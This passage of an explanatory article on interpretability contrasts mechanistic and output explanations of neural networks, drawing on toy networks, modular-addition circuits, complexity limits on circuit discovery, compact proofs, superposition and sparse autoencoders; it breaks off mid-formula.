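# Mechanistic and Output Explanations of Large Neural Networks, and Why the Mechanistic Kind Is Hard

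## What explaining a network's output can mean

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, as are many systems that classify images. An automatic process called training sets the numbers that the arithmetic depends on, so the people who build a network do not know in advance how it will work. They often cannot say why it gave a surprising or important output.

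There are two ways to explain why a network produced an output. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts and steps that produced it. An output explanation leaves out those steps and relates the output to something else: the words in the prompt that mattered, a change to the prompt that would have changed the answer, examples in the training data, or a reason the model itself writes. Because mechanistic explanations are hard to obtain for large networks, it matters a good deal how far output explanations can replace them.

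### The parts of a network

A network's parameters are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Large language models have billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they change with the input.

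A neuron is a unit with one activation. It multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, adds the results and one more parameter, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Neurons come in layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, contains the layer's neurons and works on each token separately. If r stands for the residual stream before the layer, then, leaving out a rescaling operation,

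r′ = r + Attention(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

Both steps add their output to the state, so the state at any depth equals the starting representation of the text plus everything earlier components have added. After the last layer, the network converts the state into a probability for each possible next token.

### Why reading every number is not enough

Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure. The network starts with random parameters. During training, it predicts the next word of a passage, and the procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. This step repeats trillions of times, and nobody writes down how the finished network should translate a sentence or add two numbers.

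Anyone who has full access to a neural network can read every parameter, record every activation and change either. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes studying such a network as a reversal of the usual order of science. A physicist starts from observations and looks for the mathematics behind them, whereas someone studying a neural network already has the complete, exact mathematics and needs experiments to understand it.

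David Marr analyzed information processing at three levels. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical or numerical process that carries out the procedure. For a neural network, people know nearly everything about the implementation and often very little about the algorithm.

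A printout of every multiplication behind one answer would be accurate, but it wouldn't show which ones mattered, and a reader would have to run the network again to learn its answer to the next question. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. They hold that a good explanation is shorter than what it explains and that people can use it to predict new cases. Being short isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original file but doesn't explain it.

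### The two definitions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, sets two criteria for mechanistic work. The work must study the model's internals, meaning its parameters, its activations or components built out of them. It must also support causal claims by intervention, which means changing, removing or swapping something inside the network and observing the effect on the output. A mechanistic explanation, then, is an account of the internal parts and causal steps that produced a network's output, tested by intervening on those parts.

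An output explanation makes no claim about a network's internal steps, but it can still rest on a sound experiment. If deleting the word "not" from a review flips a classifier's verdict, the word had a causal effect on the verdict, and finding this out doesn't require examining the network's internals. Barez and colleagues exclude methods that score the importance of inputs from mechanistic interpretability because these methods make no claim about internal steps. For the same reason, they exclude methods that trace an output to training examples, although many of those methods do calculations on the model's parameters.

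Some work falls between the definitions. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the grammatical subject of a sentence, from a network's activations. Probing examines the network's internals, but by itself it shows only that the information is present. Determining whether the network uses that information requires an intervention.

### Two small networks with the same answers

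Two networks small enough to work through by hand show the difference. Each has two inputs (x1 and x2), two hidden neurons (h1 and h2), and one output (y).

Network A computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2.

Network B computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2.

If each input is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), there are four cases.

| x1, x2 | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: y | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: y |
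|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks' outputs match in every row, so "the output is 1 because exactly one input is on" and "switching x1 would have changed the answer" are correct output explanations of both. Their mechanisms have little in common. In Network A, h1 holds the number of inputs that are on, and h2 becomes positive only when that number exceeds one, and then it cancels the count. Network B has no count. Its h1 is positive when x1 is larger than x2, its h2 is positive when x2 is larger than x1, and the output adds the two.

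A researcher can show the difference by intervening on h2. Holding it at zero changes Network A's output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leaves its other three outputs unchanged. The same intervention on Network B changes the output for (0, 1) from 1 to 0 but doesn't affect the output for (1, 1).

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a user asks why the answer for (0, 1) was 1 and is told that the network counted the inputs that were on and found exactly one. This explanation sounds equally good for either network, but it is true only of Network A.

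Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the terms researchers still use for this gap. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which is what ratings by human readers measure. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what led the model to its output. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

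An explanation can improve its users' performance even if it misdescribes the model, so measuring that improvement doesn't test whether the explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights words and presents them as the reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresented the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg suggested that when a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

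The worry has grown with language models, which write fluent explanations of their own answers. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call such explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful, and cite findings that they often persuade people even when the answer is wrong. A model may also give a wrong answer with an accurate account of how it got there. Researchers can't directly observe the decision process to check an explanation against it. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

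Output explanations can also be faithful. For example, "Switching x1 would have changed the answer" is true of both small networks. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the network leaves something out, so it will be wrong on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that the useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs.

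### What test behaviour leaves open

An output explanation is often better for someone who wants to know what would have to change to get a different answer. A rejected loan applicant needs to hear about income and debts, and a list of neurons would not help. The question "Why this answer?" is more ambiguous. The person asking may want to know which facts about the input mattered, or what steps led from those facts to the output. An engineer may want to know what the network will do with inputs unlike any used in testing, and output explanations are weakest for such inputs.

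The small networks show why, because they give different outputs on inputs outside the four original cases. On (2, 0), Network A gives 0 and Network B gives 2. On (0.5, 0.5), Network A gives 1 and Network B gives 0. Repeating the four original cases, however many times, would not reveal these differences, but someone who knows both mechanisms can work them out on paper.

Language models have shown the same pattern. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting parameters of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On a standard test, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences with subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply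 "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with chance at 50%. The good, nearly identical scores on the standard test were therefore almost no guide to how a copy would answer a simple new question. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it does not show how the copies differed internally.

Testing two networks on more inputs cannot always show whether they work in the same way, because some networks that work differently give the same output on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that correctly gave different explanations for Networks A and B on the four original inputs would count as unfaithful. More testing could distinguish A from B, whose outputs differ on other inputs, but it could not distinguish two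 networks described in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025). These tiny networks take the position of a pixel and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's output on every input it can receive. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and drew a skull. The researchers trained the other, by the usual method, to draw precisely the same skull. When they displayed each hidden neuron's activations as a picture, they found two very different constructions. The evolved network was orderly, while in the trained one, pieces of what should have been a single concept were scattered and mixed up with others. The researchers hypothesise that large language models have the same disorder, but the skull networks do not establish this.

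In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a network whose units feed back into one another and a chain in which signals run only one way. In both, the output after two steps depends on the input in the same way, so no number of trials that set the input and read that output can tell them apart. Also recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

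They also examined thirty recurrent networks that had been trained to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All thirty reached 100% accuracy. They swapped activations between inputs to find the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer. That group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These counts need some caution because, unlike the result for the exact pair of networks, they depend on a chosen success threshold, and two similar networks can fall just on either side of it.

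*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that evaluators who want to separate models with matching behaviour may have to record internal states as well as outputs. Barez and colleagues add that a behavioural test can confirm that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. They also say that mechanistic explanations have limits, because an experiment may find one causal route to an output and miss others, and predictions about new inputs can then fail.

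### The philosophers' account of a mechanism

Philosophers of science worked out what a mechanistic explanation is, mostly by studying biology, long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks, as Kästner and Crook do in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. A mechanistic explanation describes a system's functional organisation, meaning which parts contribute to a behaviour and how they act together to produce it. Researchers break the behaviour into sub-tasks (decomposition), assign each sub-task to a part of the system (localisation), and rebuild the system from the parts to see whether it behaves the same (recomposition). In Network A, the sub-tasks are counting and cancelling, which are localised in h1 and h2.

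The best mechanistic explanation of part of a real network is of a group of neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The group spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Researchers worked out how it combines simple edge detectors into line detectors, and line detectors into curve detectors. They then built a curve detector with the same structure, setting its parameters by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did.

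Kästner and Crook also describe a mistake by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP labelled an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. An output explanation that highlights the important parts of an image would correctly mark the label, but it would not show why the label influenced the answer more than the fruit did. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes it possible to predict others like it.

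Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic explanation more strictly. On their definition, it concerns the neural network itself rather than the software around it, refers to things that really exist in the network, follows an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and could turn out to be false. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. As an explanation of Network B, Network A is behaviourally faithful on all four original inputs but not explanatorily faithful, because for (1, 1) it gives h1 as 2 when its value in Network B is 0.

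They say the enterprise depends on the conjecture that people can understand the procedures networks use to handle new cases. Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect structures that people couldn't understand, and note that scientists invent new concepts when existing ones are inadequate. Barez and colleagues are less sure, and cite recent work suggesting that some of what networks compute may be impossible to describe faithfully in ordinary language.

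## How size and interaction limit a step-by-step account

Researchers have worked out nearly the whole mechanism of a few small networks. The best-known is a transformer that does modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 gives 2. The explanation is detailed enough to test thoroughly, but it depended on conditions that large networks may not meet.

### Adding by rotation

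Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the right answer is 37. The network has 512 neurons and four attention heads, which work in parallel, each selecting information to bring in from other tokens. Its dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

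They found that the network places numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. In the steps below, a and b are the two inputs and c is a possible answer. The angle w is 2πk/113, where the frequency k is the whole number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.

1. The network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a position on the circle, and does the same for b.
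2. The attention step and the MLP combine the two positions into the position of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the last set of parameters computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. The answer with the highest total wins.

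Wrapping happens automatically on a circle, because a turn of 150/113 of a circle ends at the same point as a turn of 37/113. With a single frequency, the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the same wrong answer about 1.4.

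Much of the evidence came from patterns in the network's parameters and activations. The parameters that convert the inputs into activations consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of these. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation.

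The researchers then replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formula. This raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, and keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Ten directions in the neurons' activations carry the five sines and five cosines, and removing these directions made the network do worse than random guessing.

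The explanation also accounted for grokking, a pattern in which networks trained on this task quickly get the training pairs right, fail on other pairs for thousands of passes through the data, and then improve abruptly. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation mechanism grew between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. The outputs alone would not have revealed this growth, because the loss on new pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the answers that the network had memorised.

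All this took "significant amounts of manual effort", as Nanda and colleagues put it, for one small network and one task. The result doesn't transfer easily. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes Fourier transforms, the mathematics behind the rotation method, as elegant but specific to modular addition. Even for modular addition, different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms, according to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). One-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which for 113 numbers would be 56 frequencies instead of five. Three years after the original analysis, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still investigating how a trained network uses these features to add precisely and why training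 reliably produces them. It offers answers for a two-layer network.

### Why more parts are worse than more work

If every part of a network contributed separately to the output, a network with a thousand times as many parts would take a thousand times as much work to explain. Interactions between parts make the work grow faster than that.

Interaction between inputs limits a step-by-step account even in the first of the two small networks described earlier, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Switching x1 on raises the output from 0 to 1 if x2 is off, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if x2 is on. The average effect of x1 is therefore zero, although x1 changes the output in every case. No single number can describe x1's contribution, because it depends on x2.

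The effect of one part of a network can depend on another part. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer. Removing just one leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who tests neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters, and would discover their role only by removing both.

Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impossible as a network grows. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 in total. Those heads form 2^144 subsets, or about 2 × 10^43. Testing only pairs takes fewer tests, but a network with a million parts still has about 5 × 10^11 pairs. At a thousand tests a second, testing every pair once on a single input would take about 16 years, and some interactions involve more than two parts.

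These figures count possible interactions, most of which may be negligible in a real network. The 512 neurons in the modular addition network form 130,816 pairs, but Nanda and colleagues didn't have to study each pair. The 433 neurons that followed the formula fell into groups by frequency, and each group affected the output scores almost entirely through the sine and cosine of its own frequency, so the researchers could study one group at a time.

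Researchers have to find out by experiment how neatly large networks divide into parts. In a discouraging early attempt in 2023, DeepMind researchers studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, did one specific task. The work took months of intensive effort, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The researchers identified a group of components that seemed to be involved, but these performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, which suggests that other parts of the model also mattered.

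### Finding the parts that matter

Nobody would need to try every subset if a fast method could go straight to the right one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, investigated whether such a method can exist. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which can work as networks on their own and also form part of most transformers. They defined a circuit as a subset of the neurons together with the connections among them, and posed two problems:

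- Given a network, one input and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input?
- Given a network and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on every possible input?

They proved that both are NP-hard. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No one has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and none exists if P ≠ NP, a conjecture with extensive support. On the same assumption, no tractable method can guarantee even a nearly minimal circuit, whether that means one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest or one whose size is within any chosen percentage of it.

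One proof by Adolfi and colleagues uses a puzzle known to be hard, which is to decide whether a group of people contains k who all know one another. For any group, they construct a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They choose the parameters so that a circuit of k + k(k−1)/2 + 2 neurons (eight when k = 3) can match the whole network if and only if the group contains k such people. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and decades of work have not produced a fast solution to it.

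*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) extends the analysis to many other questions researchers ask about networks, some of which are tractable.

| Question | For one input, or a given set | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a small circuit that gives the network's answer by itself? | Intractable | Intractable, and in a harder class |
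| Which circuit gives the network's answer and includes at least one known neuron that it cannot do without? | Tractable | Unknown |
| Is there a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Is there a small set of neurons that overlaps with every circuit able to give the answer? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Tractable | Unknown |
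| Is there a small set of input values that fixes the answer, whatever the other inputs are? | Intractable | Not applicable |

The first question is harder to answer for every input than for one, because a proposed circuit is harder to check. For one input, checking takes one run of the circuit and one of the network. But a network that takes 100 on/off values has about 10^30 possible inputs, which is too many to run. A circuit can therefore pass every test on a dataset and still fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some circuits that looked faithful in tests turned out not to be.

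The question in the second row is tractable because a researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the network's answer changes. The circuit just before the last removal still gave the right answer, and it needs the last neuron removed, though it may also contain many neurons it doesn't need. Some automated methods for finding circuits work in much this way, which may be why they often produce something useful without finding the smallest circuit.

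The last row is about an output explanation, the smallest set of inputs that guarantees an answer. Finding this set is intractable even for networks with one hidden layer, so output explanations can also be computationally hard.

These hardness results all concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works on every network, and the proofs use networks built to encode puzzles. Training could produce networks that are much easier to take apart, as it did for modular addition. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but say the evidence so far is against it. The circuit problems also require a circuit to give exactly the same answer as the whole network, while a researcher might accept small differences in the output. Work on methods with guarantees has continued, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated circuit discovery with such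 guarantees.

Explaining a network is in one respect harder than the results imply, because a circuit is only a list of parts and connections. Someone who finds the smallest circuit still has to work out what its parts do.

### Whether an explanation can be short enough

Even if researchers found all the relevant parts of a large model and worked out what each one does, their account might be too long for anyone to use. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made this argument in the AI Frontiers article.

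Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short account captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore expect any short account to lose the edge cases, the unusual inputs that no simple rule gets right. This loss is serious because edge cases are often where the risks are.

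Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

The modular addition network is consistent with this argument, because its mechanism can be described in about a paragraph and a programmer could replace the whole network with one line of code. People train large networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program in one line.

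But Hinton's remark supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hendrycks and Hiscott draw. It is good evidence that there are no rules simple enough for people to find by thinking about pedestrians. Rules that run to a thousand pages could still exist, and people might find them by studying a network that already works. A reader wouldn't have to hold all thousand pages in mind, just as a doctor can explain one illness without remembering all of biology.

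Another reply to the argument is that much of a language model's size may go to storing facts, and a long list of facts can have a short explanation. A paragraph can explain how to look up a number in a telephone directory with a million entries. The modular addition network shows that stored answers can exist alongside a general procedure, since it contained both memorised answers and the growing rotation mechanism for thousands of passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues could estimate how much of the network's performance came from each, but only because they already knew what the mechanism was.

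This reply works better for facts than for judgements. A model has to judge whether a half-hidden shape in the rain is a pedestrian, rather than look it up, and the answer may depend on hundreds of weak cues. An explanation that mentions only the three strongest could be wrong for the images that matter most.

Explaining why a model gave one answer doesn't require an account of the whole model, since much of the model may have had no effect on that answer. The complexity results partly support this narrower approach, because it's easy to check a proposed circuit on one input, although finding the smallest circuit is still intractable in the worst case. However, an account of one answer is little help in predicting what the model will do next, because it leaves out all the other edge cases. An engineer who wants to know how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations would need a new account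 for each situation, and would have to know in advance which ones to examine.

The one-paragraph limit comes from human memory, so it doesn't apply to computers. An AI system that does research could store an explanation of many gigabytes and use it to answer people's questions. The explanation would no longer need to be short, but it would still be hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues intend their results to cover every method, whether people or machines carry it out. People would also need a reason to trust answers based on an explanation they could never read.

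### Measuring the trade between length and accuracy

A mathematical proof can provide such a reason, because a computer can check every step. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used mechanistic explanations to prove that small networks reach at least a certain accuracy. They measured how the guaranteed accuracy changed as the proofs became shorter.

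Their networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting parameters, and on average they gave the right answer for 99.92% of possible inputs.

The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Each increase of one multiplies a number's share of attention by about 3.4, so a number that is three larger than another gets about 40 times as much attention. Even this simple description has edge cases. The head does not reliably copy the smallest numbers, roughly those below seven, which matters when all four numbers in a sequence are that small. This happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

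In the longest proof, a computer runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences and counts the right answers, which requires no explanation of how the network works. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of this work. For example, the researchers proved that for networks of this design, it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The network must get a more complicated sequence right if it gets all the relevant simple ones right.

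The proof has to assume that anything the explanation leaves out, even a small group of parameters, has the most harmful effect possible. This is a stricter test than the usual intervention, in which a researcher sets the unexplained parts to zero or to their average values and checks whether the network still works.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. The table gives averages for four of them. The last column shows how many quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is correct.

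| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation: run every input | about 2^47 | 99.92% | about 2^30 |
| The division into attention, copying and a direct path from input to output | about 2^25 | 95.31% | about 2^14 |
| The fact that attention increases steadily with a number's size, as well | about 2^21 | 70.2% | about 2^13 |
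| Cheap estimates for attention and the direct path, as well | about 2^21 | 28.3% | about 2^13 |

The first step, which uses a rough understanding of the network's structure, makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof only about 16 times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so these drops reflect only how much the researchers could prove about them.

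Some of the proofs treat the attention pattern as if a single component, the size of the number, explained all of it. This is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others, and where it was closer, proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore be used to grade how faithful an explanation is, regardless of how convincing anyone finds it.

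The main obstacle was noise. A hundred random errors of +1 or −1 will typically add up to about 10 in either direction, because most of them cancel. Someone who can't explain why they cancel has to allow for a total of 100 in a proof. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each group of attention parameters separately. Every error was small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation, in terms people could understand, for why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, this will be a bigger problem for deep networks than for theirs, which had one layer.

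The experiment supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that shortening an explanation loses something, though it also shows that the loss can be small at first, at least for a simple task. It doesn't show how large the loss would be for a language model. Even the shortest proofs in the table involve about two million operations, for a network that only picks the largest of four numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace strict proof with estimates of what typically happens.

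### A theory of averages

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, because pressure is an average over a huge number of them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of this kind, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging for neural networks. It would use a few measurable quantities to describe training and the overall properties of trained networks, and would aim for accurate predictions of the average case instead of guarantees about the worst case. They think the central obstacle is the complexity of neural networks, since researchers can already measure everything inside them.

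Scaling laws are their most familiar example. The average error of a language model on new text falls in a predictable way as the model gets larger, provided that data and computing power keep up. The relationship has the form

L = A · N^(−α)

where L is the part of the error that size can reduce, N is the number of parameters, and A and α are constants that researchers measure. If α were 0.1, doubling the number of parameters would reduce L by about 7%. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computing power. Nobody can yet reliably calculate the value of α in advance from the data and the design of a realistic network.

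Another regularity has a partial explanation. In the simplest form of training, each step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, by a distance proportional to a setting called the learning rate, η. Picture the loss as a valley with curvature λ. If a parameter is at distance θ from the bottom, one step takes it to

θ′ = (1 − ηλ)θ

When the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the bottom and leaves the parameter farther from it than before. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it. This happens across different network designs, and theorists have explained much of why the curvature stops rising.

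Such laws let engineers choose some training settings on a small model and then use them on a large one, but they don't explain individual outputs. A scaling law predicts the average error over many words, and two models with the same average error can answer the same question differently, as the hundred copies of BERT did. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They compare it to physics and compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect each field to help the other. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend starting from a higher level, but with patterns of activity across many neurons in a finished model, while Simon and colleagues focus on how training produces the model.

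Simon and colleagues help mechanistic interpretability most directly by offering a way to examine its assumptions. Researchers in the field often assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, that each feature or circuit occupies a limited part of the network, that only a few are active on any one input, and that complicated computations are combinations of simpler ones. If these assumptions hold, a network is much easier to explain than the number of possible interactions suggests. A theory of training could specify when they should hold.

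## Finding the units a network computes with

To explain a network mechanistically, we have to identify its parts. The account of modular addition took only four steps because it described the network in terms of sines and cosines rather than its 512 individual neurons. Nobody knows in advance which units are right for a language model. They could be single neurons, groups of neurons or directions that run across a whole layer. A poor choice can make a simple procedure look very complicated.

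Single neurons are the obvious units to try first, because they belong to the network itself and a researcher can switch one off and see what changes. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) adds that anyone can read the same neuron again on other inputs, or at another stage of training, and compare the results. Most of the field still gave up on neurons and worked for several years with units that a second network has to learn. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had argued against neurons announced that he had misread the evidence.

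### Why neurons looked unreadable

In 2020 Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. One of the classifier's neurons responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. An observer can't tell from the InceptionV1 neuron's activation alone whether the image shows a cat or a car, so any explanation that uses it to account for a later neuron is ambiguous too.

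Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which one language model described the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations. About 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable on the most generous measure. Cammarata gives both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay that reopened the question, to show how bad things looked at the time.

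### Storing more features than neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues worked it out in small artificial networks in 2022.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and the network has three features to store. It can give them three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

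d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is active, the network adds the feature's direction to the layer's activations. To read the feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that direction and adds the results. ReLU then replaces the sum with zero if it is negative.

| Active features | Activations | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
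|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the later layer recovers it perfectly. With two, it recovers the right features at half their true strength, and with three, the directions cancel and it recovers nothing.

How well this arrangement works depends on how rare the features are. If each one is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.03% of inputs. A network that gave features 1 and 2 a neuron each and ignored feature 3 would make a mistake on 1% of inputs, more than 30 times as often. But if each feature were active half the time, both arrangements would make mistakes on half of all inputs. Large layers also have room for many more directions with little overlap. Two random directions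 in a layer of 1,000 neurons typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 here.

In this example, the first neuron reacts to all three features, and the second is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. Someone who studied the neurons separately would find them polysemantic, although the network has three distinct features and handles rare ones well.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, two neurons could represent two features, one that raises both neurons' activations and one that raises the first and lowers the second. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features' directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. A polysemantic neuron is therefore only weak evidence that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

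### Learning a dictionary of features

If features are overlapping directions, a researcher needs a way to find them without knowing beforehand what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train for this purpose. Its encoder converts a layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. In the standard version,

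f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

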